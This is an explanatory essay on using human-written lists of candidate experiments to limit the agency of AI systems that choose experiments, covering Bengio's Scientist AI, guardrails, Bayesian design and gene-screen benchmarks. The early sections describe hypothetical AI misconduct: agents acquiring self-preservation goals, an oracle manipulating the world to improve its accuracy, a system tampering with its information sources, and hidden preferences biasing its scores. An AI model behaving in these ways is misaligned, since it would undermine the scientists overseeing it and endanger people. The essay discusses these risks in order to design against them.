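# Human-written lists of candidate experiments as a limit on automated experiment choice

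## Background: predictors, experiments and degrees of agency

Automated experiment choice is the use of a computer model to help decide which experiment a laboratory runs next. Suppose a laboratory wants to know why a strain of bacteria survives an antibiotic. Its scientists think the bacteria either pump the drug out of the cell or make an enzyme that breaks it down. They list twenty experiments that might show which explanation is right, a model scores each one, and they run the one that scores highest. Then they ask the same model to invent a twenty-first. The model has not changed, but it is no longer limited to experiments the scientists thought of, and it can propose any procedure that words can describe, including one whose dangers nobody in the laboratory would recognise.

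The twenty experiments are a *candidate list*, the finite set of experiments from which a model may choose. In a *fixed-list design*, scientists write the list and the model only scores it or picks from it. In *open-ended generation*, the model composes the experiments itself. A laboratory deciding between the two needs to know how far the list's length and authorship limit the system's *effective agency*. This is the extent to which the system's own choices, rather than those of the people around it, determine what happens. The laboratory also needs to consider the drawback of a fixed list, which is that the model can never propose a decisive experiment that nobody on the staff thought of.

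### A model that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design for Scientist AI, a powerful model with no goals of its own that would only explain data and answer questions. They are worried about AI agents, which are systems that act in pursuit of a goal. They argue that both current ways of training agents, rewarding them and having them imitate people, can produce unintended goals, including self-preservation.

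It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations so far and assigns each a probability given those observations. These probabilities together are called the *posterior*. To compute it, one multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The prior is higher for simpler theories and halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit the data equally well but one takes ten more bits to state, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the other.

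The other part, the inference machine, answers queries. Each query pairs a question X, including any context it needs, with a possible answer Y, and the machine outputs the probability of Y given X. It does this by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Suppose the pump theory has posterior probability 0.7 and the enzyme theory 0.3, and experiment 7 adds a chemical that blocks the pumps. If the bacteria die with probability 0.9 under the pump theory and 0.2 under the enzyme theory, the machine should output 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. In real science, no computer can sum over every possible theory, so the proposal is to train neural networks to approximate the result. Researchers have so far tried the proposed methods only on short theories in particular domains.

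A *predictor* is a model that outputs probabilities for outcomes and is not trained to bring about any outcome. Two features are meant to keep it from becoming an agent. First, any consistent query has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained model could not adjust its answer to influence events, though a real network only approximates that answer. Second, the model keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always returns the same probability, and the model has nowhere to store a goal while working towards it, as an agent would need to.

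### Why experiments are the awkward case

When a laboratory acts on a predictor's score for a candidate experiment, the score helps determine which cultures grow, which reagents someone mixes and which data exist afterwards. A rain forecast, by contrast, has no effect on the weather. The rule or program that turns scores into a choice of experiment is called a *selector*. It can be a single line of code that returns the entry with the highest score, but adding it changes what the whole system is. For example, a program that grades chess moves is a classifier, but once somebody starts playing whichever move it grades highest, it becomes for practical purposes a chess player, even though its weights haven't changed.

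Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a question-answering machine, or oracle, still affects the world through the people who read its answers. If it were trained to maximise its long-run accuracy, it could gain by making the world easier to predict. A prediction can also change what it predicts, as an election forecast may, and when several different forecasts would each come true if published, accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish. Scoring a list of experiments avoids much of this last difficulty because the queries are conditional. The model predicts, for example, what would happen to the bacteria if the laboratory ran experiment 7, and its answer does not change how the bacteria would respond. But the answers do affect which experiments the laboratory runs, and only the predictions for those experiments are tested. If the model wrongly rates experiment 12 as useless,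 the laboratory will not run it and so will not discover the error.

Experiments raise a further problem, because a system that seeks information might tamper with the source instead of learning from it. A common measure of an experiment's worth is its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the competing theories, in bits, that one predicts from it. The proposed remedy is to exclude such tampering from the scope of the experiment and to treat the model's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in the query. The exclusion takes little effort when scientists have written a list of twenty protocols, because they don't include procedures such as reconfiguring the plate reader. If the generation is open-ended, someone has to word the exclusion to cover every procedure the model might compose.

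The full research loop is harder to reconcile with the ban on memory. The authors explain that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and including the resulting observations in the next query. Their own research cycle has nearly the same structure. The model's posterior over theories is used to choose an informative experiment, humans perform or simulate it, and the new data are added to the old before the cycle repeats. The model itself may retain nothing, but the laboratory's records serve as its memory, and their contents depend on earlier scores. The research cycle still has two safeguards: the scientific query is about what an experiment would reveal, and people decide whether to act on the answer. The second safeguard disappears once a robot runs whatever experiment the selector returns.

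The authors add a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate passes a threshold. In their version, another instance of Scientist AI makes the estimate, and it can reject an action that is harmful on only some plausible readings of the safety rule. They propose training a generator of candidate experiments instead of asking scientists for a list, because nobody could list all possible experiments. A design that uses their predictor with a fixed list is therefore stricter than their proposal.

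### Agency as a matter of degree

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components, and a system can have more or less of each, so on their account there is no yes-or-no answer to whether a predictor with a selector attached is an agent. *Affordances* are the range of actions open to a system, and so the range of outcomes it could cause. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who has no affordances, however intelligent they are. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only fits the probabilities of what it observes has no preferences, but it acquires one if its makers artificially give one class double weight. *Intelligence* covers knowledge and the ability to learn and to reason with it.

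The authors think that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers that concern them, so removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. Their design nonetheless limits two of them, affordances and goal-directedness, because agency comes in degrees and they want a second barrier in case the first is incomplete.

A candidate list limits a system's affordances, the actions available to it. With twenty entries, the predictor and selector together can start only one of twenty laboratory procedures, all written by a scientist, or none if the selector may decline them all. The limit is appealing because it holds regardless of the scores or how the model produced them, so people can know it is there without understanding the model. A similar, older idea is the low-bandwidth Oracle, a question-answering system that can only choose from a short set of answers. The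 limit assumes that the choice is the system's only output. Scientist AI would also explain its answers, and those explanations can influence the scientists who read them in ways the list doesn't restrict.

The list does not change the other two components, the model's knowledge and its goal-directedness. The model has the same knowledge whether it scores twenty listed experiments or proposes its own. If experiment 7 would also breed resistance to a second drug, and the model's theories imply this but the scientists have missed it, the list does not close that gap. Training may also have left the model with a preference that biases its scores towards experiments with a particular side effect. The list limits what such a preference can obtain but does not remove it. The selector adds an explicit preference of its own, since a rule that always picks the most informative experiment favours some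 states of the laboratory over others.

### The disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, aims to keep hidden preferences out of the model. It requires what it calls consequence-invariant training. The training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for deciding which saved version to keep must contain no signal that rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

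Any agency the system needs is then in separate code, the scaffold, which calls the predictor and decides what to release according to explicit criteria that people can audit. The scaffold's guardrail compares the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1−p)), if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. It blocks the release if the rise reaches a threshold. A rise in the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 0.27% is one unit on this scale. The comparison treats withholding as the cautious option, which is usually right for an experiment but less obviously right for a trial in which patients are waiting for treatment.

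The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose use behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount. At every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted into bands of similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the result depends almost entirely on the claim that both numbers are small. The paper's argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. To do grave damage through a mental-health chatbot, for instance, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with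 each of 100 users. If each error had a one-in-a-hundred chance and the errors were independent, the probability would be 10^−20,000, a figure given only for scale. The argument for a small C is that training without any signal about consequences does not directly select for dangerous predictors. Both arguments seem plausible, but the paper concedes that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and that empirical tests could refute a small R but not certify one.

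Bengio and colleagues say little about experiments. Their only passage on running them, in an appendix, addresses the objection that a competitive system would have to experiment, gather information and adapt. They reply that the scaffold or human beings can supply this agency while the predictor remains as it is, and they note that the whole system can be agentic even if the predictor is not. Results from tools may enter a query as context. Observations that follow from the predictor's answers may be added to the data for a later training run, but the current run must not learn from them. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss how to choose an experiment or who should write the options. They leave the design of agents built on the predictor to future work, and their guarantees do not cover its use inside an agentic system.

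Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, describe the same division of labour more plainly. The scaffold receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates their likely consequences. Explicit safety criteria then determine whether an action is allowed, sent to a human for approval or stopped. In their example, the scaffold proposes a software patch, and the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. A fixed-list design can keep the predictor and the safety criteria, but scientists do the planning and the scaffold only selects from their list.

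That substitution matters because the theorem covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, unless the mistake is very large. It also excludes honest errors that come from too little data or computing power. But the choice of an experiment can depend on a single prediction. If one of the twenty entries would produce a dangerous strain, and the predictor underestimates that danger once because it has too little data, the harm requires no coordination. Protection against such an error has to come from the scientists, who can leave the entry off the list or catch it before anyone runs the experiment.

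## How a model scores a fixed list of experiments

A fixed-list design needs a formula that turns the predictor's probabilities into one score per experiment. The usual formula comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that Rainforth, Foster and colleagues review in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023).

### One turn of the cycle

Take the laboratory with the resistant bacteria again. Suppose its list has only three entries, and the scientists think the pump theory and the enzyme theory equally likely. One turn of the cycle then goes like this:

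1. The scientists write the candidate list. Experiment A adds a chemical that blocks the pumps, B adds a weaker blocker, and C doubles the dose of antibiotic. They also settle what counts as a positive result, here that the bacteria die.
2. The predictor gives the probability of a positive result for each experiment under each theory, which takes six queries.
3. A formula combines those six probabilities with the current posterior and returns three scores.
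4. The selector returns the experiment with the highest score.
5. People run that experiment and record the result.
6. Bayes' rule updates the posterior, with the old posterior serving as the prior for the new result.

The cycle then starts again with the new posterior and the same list, unless somebody edits it. Only step 2 needs the model. Steps 3, 4 and 6 are arithmetic, and a scientist could redo them by hand for a list this short. If the selector returns an experiment that looks odd, the scientists can trace the choice back to six numbers and ask which is wrong.

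The usual score is expected information gain. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experiments this way in 1956, for cases where, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* puts it, the purpose is simply to gain knowledge. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the theories have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropy falls to 0 when one theory is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

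gain(e) = H(now) − Σ P(result | e) × H(after that result),

where the sum runs over the possible results. For experiment A, a positive result has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If it occurs, the pump theory rises to 0.9, and a 0.9/0.1 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A negative result gives the mirror image, also 0.47 bits. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

| Experiment | P(positive) if pumps | P(positive) if enzyme | Expected entropy afterwards | Expected gain (bits) |
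|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

All three results are equally hard to predict, since each experiment has an even chance of coming out positive. A rule that ran whichever experiment had the least predictable result would therefore rank A and C equally. Such rules, called uncertainty sampling, are common in machine learning, as Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk note in their 2024 survey, *Optimal experimental design*. Expected information gain does better here because it subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if one knew which theory was true, which for C is all of it.

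Suppose the laboratory runs A and the bacteria die. The pump theory now has a probability of 0.9, a second run of A scores 0.21 bits, and B scores 0.01. If the bacteria survive the second run, the theories return to even odds and the uncertainty rises back to one bit. A single result can therefore leave the scientists less certain than before, but their uncertainty averaged over the possible results never increases.

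*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the formula, including its logarithm, from a rule for grading forecasts. Under this rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. Expected information gain is how much she can expect her score to improve after seeing the result. The logarithm is also convenient because the gains from successive experiments add up, in expectation, to the gain from the whole series.

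The score is harder to compute when results are continuous measurements and theories have adjustable parameters, so computers estimate it by simulation. They repeatedly draw a theory and a result, and for each draw they run a further simulation to estimate the result's average probability across the theories. According to Huan and colleagues, the basic version of this method tends to overestimate the gain by an amount that varies between experiments, so it can misrank a list. Halving its error also takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for ordinary simulation. Rainforth and colleagues describe newer estimators that remove the bias and need only the ordinary fourfold increase. A laboratory with a few theories and yes-or-no results can compute its scores exactly, given the predictor's probabilities.

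### Seeking information or seeking a result

The list could include a fourth entry, experiment D, which kills the bacteria with probability 0.95 under both theories. A laboratory looking for a treatment should run D, but one looking for the mechanism would learn nothing from it because its expected information gain is zero.

The standard method for seeking a good result is Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the maximum of a quantity, such as the yield of a reaction, when each measurement is expensive. One popular score is expected improvement, the average amount by which the next measurement would beat the best so far. Such scores give some credit to conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain, but only because the maximum may lie there. Huan and colleagues call the two problems "essentially different", since someone who wants the highest yield doesn't need to know the yield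 everywhere else.

Both cases can use the same list and predictor, with only the formula in step 3 changing. Whoever writes that formula therefore has a good deal of control over what the system does. A selector that maximises yield favours experiments with high predicted yields, whereas one that maximises information doesn't favour any particular physical outcome. Neither formula includes a term for harm, so a guardrail or a human reader has to catch dangerous entries.

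Other scores use no theories at all. *Emulating Expert Insight* (2023), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that optimisation software always requires a quantity to maximise, while many users of an X-ray facility only want to map how a material behaves. Its score rates a measurement highly if the result differs sharply from results under similar conditions. In two simulated tests, choosing measurements by this score gave roughly a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid with the same number of measurements. On real data from barium titanate, however, the grid reconstructed the material's overall composition as well or better, though it did not concentrate measurements on the transitions between phases.

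### What a candidate list can look like

People may have looked at every entry on a candidate list or at none. In the bacteria laboratory, a scientist wrote each of the twenty protocols, and a colleague can read them all in an afternoon and question why any of them was included.

More often, scientists give ranges of settings and a program generates every combination. Five temperatures, five acidity levels and five concentrations of each of two reagents make 625 experiments, more than anyone will read. At Brookhaven, experts making gold nanoparticles varied the volumes of four liquids totalling 40 microlitres. They worked through 375 conditions in a grid search, sometimes intervening by hand. The program can also prune the grid. The procedure in *Bayesian D-Optimal Design of Experiments with Quantitative and Qualitative Responses* (2023) generates every combination of settings, then discards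 those for which a statistical model puts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome outside the range 0.15 to 0.85. This is sensible because a nearly certain outcome teaches little, but it means that the list already depends partly on a model before scoring begins.

A list can also be ready-made, such as a supplier's catalogue of compounds or all the genes in a genome. Choosing from such a list closely resembles pool-based active learning, a machine-learning method in which a program picks which items from a large pool of unlabelled data a person should label next. Scientists choose the list and the procedure they will apply to each entry, such as deleting one gene and measuring growth. They can learn much of what they need to know about thousands of entries by reading that procedure once, but they can't learn from it which compound in a catalogue is explosive.

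People can vouch for each entry in a handwritten list, but only for the ranges in a grid and the inclusion rule of a library. A grid can contain dangerous combinations even when each range is safe on its own. For example, two reagents may each be harmless alone at every permitted concentration but react violently when both concentrations and the temperature are at their maximum. An information score can favour such extreme combinations for reasons unrelated to danger.

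### Closed theories and closed experiments

The scoring formula needs a list of experiments and a list of theories, each of which can be open or closed. In the three-experiment example, both are closed. If the laboratory kept its two theories but asked a model to invent new experiments to tell them apart, only the list of experiments would be open. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI leaves both open.

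Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, try the remaining combination, in which the experiments stay within a fixed space of allowed settings while a language model keeps proposing new theories as equations. Their example is a drug that slows an enzyme down, either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on or by attaching elsewhere. The equations for these two mechanisms may both fit the first measurements, but they predict different results when a large amount of the molecule is added. A numerical program fits each equation's parameters, weights the equations by how well they account for the data, and picks the settings with the highest expected information gain. This gain includes information about which equation is right and about the values of its parameters. The language model then receives information about where the current equations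 fit badly and proposes others.

Yuh and colleagues open the list of theories because more data cannot add a theory that nobody has proposed. In one run the correct equation was missing at first, but the language model proposed it after nine observations, and it later ranked highest. On four simulated benchmarks the method ended with lower prediction error than the rival systems. It also beat a version that picked its experiments at random on both benchmarks where they made that comparison, though on one of them the alternatives had nearly caught up by the end. They have not yet tried the method in a real laboratory.

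Another of their tests compared a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) with a numerical program at judging theories. Given twelve candidate equations, one of them correct, and twenty observations, the language model picked the correct equation 79.3% of the time and the program 84.8%. The language model did slightly better on the enzyme benchmark and clearly better on a benchmark of altered physical laws, so the case for using the program rests more on people being able to check its arithmetic than on its accuracy.

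Letting a model add theories gives it no new experiments to run, but it can change which experiment gets run. Suppose a model adds a third theory to the bacteria example, that the antibiotic has lost strength in storage. Under this theory, doubling the dose (experiment C) is certain to kill the bacteria, while experiment A is equally likely to kill them or not. If the new theory takes half the probability and the other two keep a quarter each, A's score falls to 0.27 bits and C's rises from zero to 0.31, so the selector now picks C. Because a model can steer the choice in this way, scientists who rely on a closed list of experiments have reason to review the theories as well.

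### Candidate sets in the statistics of design

Statisticians used candidate lists decades before anyone thought of them as a restraint on a machine, and mostly regarded them as a nuisance. The field of experimental design grew out of agricultural trials, where Ronald Fisher and his collaborators worked out how to arrange plots to make a test as sensitive as possible. By the middle of the twentieth century, others had turned the choice of layout into a mathematical optimization problem. In this literature, a design is a whole set of runs, say twenty, chosen from a list of possible runs called the candidate set. Under a popular criterion called D-optimality, the best design is the one that minimizes the joint margin of error on all of a model's parameters.

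In 1972 Valerii Fedorov published an exchange algorithm for finding such a set. *Optimal Design of Experiments for Nonlinear Response Surface Models* (2018) explains that users first divide the continuous range of settings into a finite number of candidate points. In the point-exchange version it describes, the algorithm starts from a random design, calculates how much replacing a given run with a given candidate would improve the design, and makes swaps until none helps. Users repeat this from several random starts and keep the best design.

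The selected design can only be as good as the candidates. *Least Squares Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2017), a review of sampling methods, notes that the design depends on which candidates are supplied and therefore recommends a large set. But large sets soon become unmanageable. Ten factors at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, and at five levels they give nearly ten million.

Meyer and Nachtsheim (1995), in *The coordinate-exchange algorithm for constructing exact optimal experimental designs*, eliminated the candidate set. Their algorithm changes one setting of one run at a time, such as the temperature of run 6, and keeps the change if the design improves. For twenty runs with ten factors at three levels, one pass involves at most 600 comparisons, while trying every candidate in place of every run would take about 1.2 million. They report that for problems with ten or more factors,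 their method typically ran at least a hundred times faster than standard candidate-set procedures, with no loss in design quality. The algorithm can get stuck on a design that no single change improves, and *Revisiting the effect of greediness on the efficacy of exchange algorithms* (2023) mentions advice to restart it several thousand times. The same paper calls it the most popular algorithm in the field. *Coordinate-Exchange Algorithm* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used commercial package JMP, still describes it as the method behind custom designs. Fedorov's approach is also still used, for instance in the R package *cvxoptdes* (2026), which first solves an easier continuous version of the problem and then swaps candidate points to reach a whole number of runs.

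This history shows that faster computers make a candidate list unnecessary only for some problems. Meyer and Nachtsheim could drop the list because ten settings with known ranges describe every experiment in their problem. Their algorithm can change any of the ten settings but cannot add an eleventh, so the limit on affordances remains in the form of ranges. Bengio and colleagues also do without a list, but they have in mind scientific experiments in general, which have no fixed set of settings. Dropping the list there would also remove the limit, unless someone supplied another.

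### Where the scores mislead

The formula assumes that one of the listed theories is true. Because their probabilities must add up to one, evidence against one theory counts in favour of the others, even if all of them are wrong. If the bacteria actually survive by some third mechanism, under which experiment A is a coin toss, the selector will still keep choosing A, because A scores higher than B and C at any posterior short of certainty. Each positive result multiplies the odds of the pump theory by nine, and each negative result divides them by nine. After a hundred runs, a surplus of ten positive or ten negative results would be unremarkable, yet it would put the odds at about 3.5 billion to one in favour of a false theory.

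A human statistician would notice that the bacteria died about half the time, which neither theory predicted. None of the six steps checks for this kind of mismatch. The check has to come from outside the procedure, as when Yuh and colleagues show their language model where the equations fit badly.

A wrong theory also distorts the choice of what to measure. If scientists assume that growth rises with temperature in a straight line, the most informative temperatures for estimating the line are always the highest and lowest allowed. If growth actually peaks at a middle temperature, the selector will never choose temperatures near the peak, and the data won't reveal the mistake. Rainforth and colleagues use linear regression as their extreme example of this problem. They warn that such a system can occasionally get stuck on nearly identical experiments and produce a poor dataset. They also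 note that researchers have proposed only a few practical remedies.

Even with the right theories, the predictor's probabilities may be wrong, and the cycle uses them both to choose the experiment and to interpret its result. If the predictor gives C the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, C will tie with A for the top score. If the laboratory then runs C, a coin toss will raise the probability of one theory to 90%. The Brookhaven team had a similar problem when it compared its score with one based on a fitted model. The model-based score depended strongly on the number of clusters the researchers had specified, and with few measurements it did worse than a plain grid. The more experiments a list contains, the more likely it is that an error put the top one there.

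The selector picks an experiment even when nothing on the list is worth running. With only B and C to choose from, it picks B, which scores 0.03 bits. If the pump theory is true, it takes an average of about 27 runs of B to reach the nine-to-one odds that one positive result of A would give. When every score is close to zero, the differences between scores may be smaller than the estimation errors, in which case chance decides which experiment the laboratory runs. Yuh and colleagues' procedure runs the highest-scoring experiment each time until it reaches a fixed number of experiments. A laboratory can instead set a minimum score and have the selector choose nothing when no entry reaches it. The scientists then learn that they need a better list, though not what to put on it.

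But a near-zero score does not by itself show that the list is poor. An experiment's expected gain cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty, which is only 0.08 bits once one theory has a probability of 99%. Scores that low may mean that the scientists already have the right answer. However, the scores would be just as low if the theory at 99% were false, and then a new experiment of the right kind could be very useful.

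## What systems have achieved with fixed lists

Chemists have had good results with programs that choose experiments from lists written by people. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields and colleagues (2021) listed 1,728 ways to run one palladium-catalysed reaction by combining a set of ligands, bases, solvents, temperatures and concentrations. A Bayesian optimisation program searched the list for the highest yield, choosing a few reactions at a time. Expert chemists and engineers searched the same list in an online game. The experts made better first choices, but the program soon overtook them. On average it needed fewer experiments to reach a high yield, and its results varied less from one attempt to the next.

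In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger and colleagues (2020) gave a similar program a much longer list. Chemists chose the possible ingredients of a mixture that uses light to make hydrogen from water, and the program chose the amounts. With ten variables, the list was far too long to test in full. Over eight days, a robot ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the initial formulations. The initial formulations are a weaker baseline than a panel of experts, because comparing against them doesn't show how a chemist or a simpler program would have done with the same 688 experiments.

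In some later systems, language models choose the experiments. In *OPERA* (2026), models including GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 choose the next step of a simulated optical experiment from a fixed set of operations. Other tests replay stored data. In the barium titanate test in *Emulating Expert Insight*, for example, the program chose a temperature and the researchers interpolated the result from measurements taken every 5°C. Replaying data can't show whether a system would work in a real laboratory, but it lets researchers run the same search many times with different methods of choosing experiments. The studies of gene selection depend on these repeated runs.

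### Choosing genes to switch off

A CRISPR screen switches genes off or turns them down, each in separate cells, and measures what changes, such as how much of an immune signal the cells produce. A gene is a *hit* if its effect passes a threshold set in advance. The human genome provides a ready-made candidate list of about 19,000 protein-coding genes. Usually only a small fraction of them are hits, so a laboratory that can't afford to test them all needs a good guess about where to start.

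*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose which genes to test. In each of five rounds, the model receives a description of the experiment and the results so far, then names 128 genes to test next, for a total of 640. The test results came from six completed screens. Five covered more than 18,000 genes each, and the sixth covered 1,061 and used smaller batches. The model normally names genes from memory, without seeing the list. The program shows it a summary of the remaining genes only if it keeps naming invalid or repeated ones.

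With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system found on average 21% more hits than the best conventional method on each screen, or about 17 extra genes. Most of that gain comes from one screen, which measured the growth of CAR-T cells, a type of engineered immune cell. There the model found 13.0% of the hits and the best conventional method found 6.9%. On the other five screens, the model did between 11% worse and 11% better, with an average gain of about 4%, based on the rounded figures in the results table. The CAR-T result is more impressive because the data were unpublished, so the model can't have memorised them, but it comes from only one screen.

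The advantage was larger, at 46%, for genes that cells can survive without. These genes are a better test of biological knowledge, since switching off an essential gene has a strong effect in almost any screen. Roohani and colleagues also included a human baseline, but across all genes it did no better than random picking on five of the six screens, which makes the baseline hard to compare with the experts in the chemistry game.

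Another test used a longer list of 100,576 pairs of genes to switch off together. After five rounds of 32 pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found 40.0 hits on average, compared with 45.1 for the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku and 16.4 for random picking. The test did not compare either model with a conventional method.

Roohani and colleagues thought the model both drew on existing knowledge of biology and learned from the results. They ran 30 rounds of 32 genes on a screen for interferon-gamma, an immune signal, and the model did best when it was given both the purpose of the experiment and the results. Given only the results, it started badly but eventually overtook a version given only the purpose.

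### The scrambled-feedback test

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested more directly whether the model learns from its results by giving it false ones. After each round they shuffled the outcomes among the genes, so the model received realistic measurements and a realistic share of hits, but attached to the wrong genes. A model that learns usefully from its results should find fewer hits when the outcomes are shuffled.

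The tests used five screens, each covering more than 18,000 genes, with five rounds of 128 picks. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alongside the random baseline. IL2 and IFNG are screens for the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma.

| Screen | Hits available | True feedback | Scrambled feedback | Random picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
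| IL2 | 654 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23.8 |
| IFNG | 920 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 26.0 |
| Carnevale | 943 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Sanchez | 924 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 924 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 |

On the IL2 screen, 654 of the 18,000 genes are hits, so 640 random picks should find about 640 × 654/18,000 ≈ 23 hits, close to the measured 23.8. Claude found about two and a half times as many, whether its feedback was true or scrambled. Over all five screens, it found 265 hits with true feedback and 270 with scrambled feedback. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, also showed no consistent benefit from true feedback.

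The model did no better than chance on the Sanchez screen. Roohani and colleagues had reported about 61 hits there, nearly twice what Gupta and colleagues got with the same public code. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes to the underlying model might explain the gap. Such results are hard to build on, because a laboratory that relies on a commercial model may find that its selector has changed between experiments.

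### How the conventional methods compared

Gupta and colleagues also claim that classical methods "consistently outperform" language-model agents. They tested two such methods, a linear bandit and a Gaussian process. The linear bandit fits a straight-line relation between a gene's numerical description and its effect, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the genes with the highest totals. The Gaussian process predicts similar effects for genes with similar descriptions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Both used gene descriptions taken from the language model's internal representations. This was meant to give them the same prior knowledge as the agents, so that any advantage would have to come from better use of the results.

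These were the average hits when all the methods used Llama:

| Screen | Linear bandit | Gaussian process | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 35 | 147.8 | 39.4 |
| IFNG | 72 | 23 | 44 |
| Carnevale | 38 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
| Sanchez | 39 | 27.6 | 23.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 42 | 30 | 43.6 |

"Consistently" is too strong for these figures. The language model narrowly led on Sanchez Down, and on the other screens the winner was sometimes the bandit and sometimes the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process did very well on IL2 but worse than random picking on the other four. A laboratory has to choose its method before it knows which will win, so it can't count on getting the better of the two.

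The evidence for using the linear bandit alone is fairly good. It beat the language model on three of five screens when the model was Llama and on all five when it was Qwen. In a separate comparison, it beat a version of BioDiscoveryAgent that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a gene-search tool on all four screens with available figures. On IL2, for instance, it found 110 hits, compared with the agent's 65.4.

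*LLM-guided acquisition improves pathway-specific Perturb-seq design under experimental budgets* reports that common selection rules based on uncertainty or curated biological knowledge often fail to beat random selection. Its method uses uncertainty only to draw up a shortlist, which a language model then re-ranks.

Gupta and colleagues got better results by having the language model name only five genes and a program fill the batch with the untested genes most similar to them. With Llama, a model of only 8 billion parameters, this hybrid method found 163.3 hits on IL2. With Claude 4 Sonnet it found 179.4, which fell to 76 when random genes replaced the model's five. The model's choices were evidently useful, even if it made poor use of the results.

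### Repeats with the models of 2026

The result of the scrambled-feedback test no longer holds for every model. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, repeated the test at Owkin, a biotechnology company, on a library of about 8,000 genes. The screen recorded how switching off each gene changed how cells looked under a microscope. In each search, a model chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds to find those that affected one visual feature. The team tested ten features and ran each search ten times.

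Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.3 hits on average with true feedback, 18.4 with scrambled feedback and 20.4 with none. A Gaussian process found 19.5 and random picking 11.0. True feedback helped on all ten features. In the logs, when one member of a protein complex turned out to be a hit, the model went on to test the other members, which may be how the feedback helped. But the program also added the most common opening letters of the successful genes' names to the prompt, and related genes often have similar names. Some of the gain may come from this hint, which a few lines of ordinary code can produce.

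The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.8 hits with feedback and 20.1 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. One reason may be that about 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the library, even though its prompt included the list. They were real genes, often from sensible families, but the program replaced them with random ones. The share of proposed genes outside the library rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth. For Sonnet 4.6, the overall share was about 9%. Wainrib and colleagues note that the two models may also differ in other relevant ways, such as their knowledge of biology.

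In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test at Genentech. They assembled 1,389 past screens and held back 20 for the final test, each covering 18,000 to 22,000 genes. Roohani and colleagues had used six screens, and Hao, Lee and colleagues (2025), who claimed in *PerTurboAgent* to beat the earlier agents, also used a small collection. Models again chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. Edwards and colleagues hid the results instead of scrambling them, so the model saw which genes it had already tested but not which were hits.

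Hiding the experimental results made every model tested this way slightly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as expected from random picking when it saw the results, and 4.38 times as many when it didn't. For GLM-5.1, an open model, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. For both models, roughly nine-tenths of the advantage over chance came from what the model knew before the first experiment.

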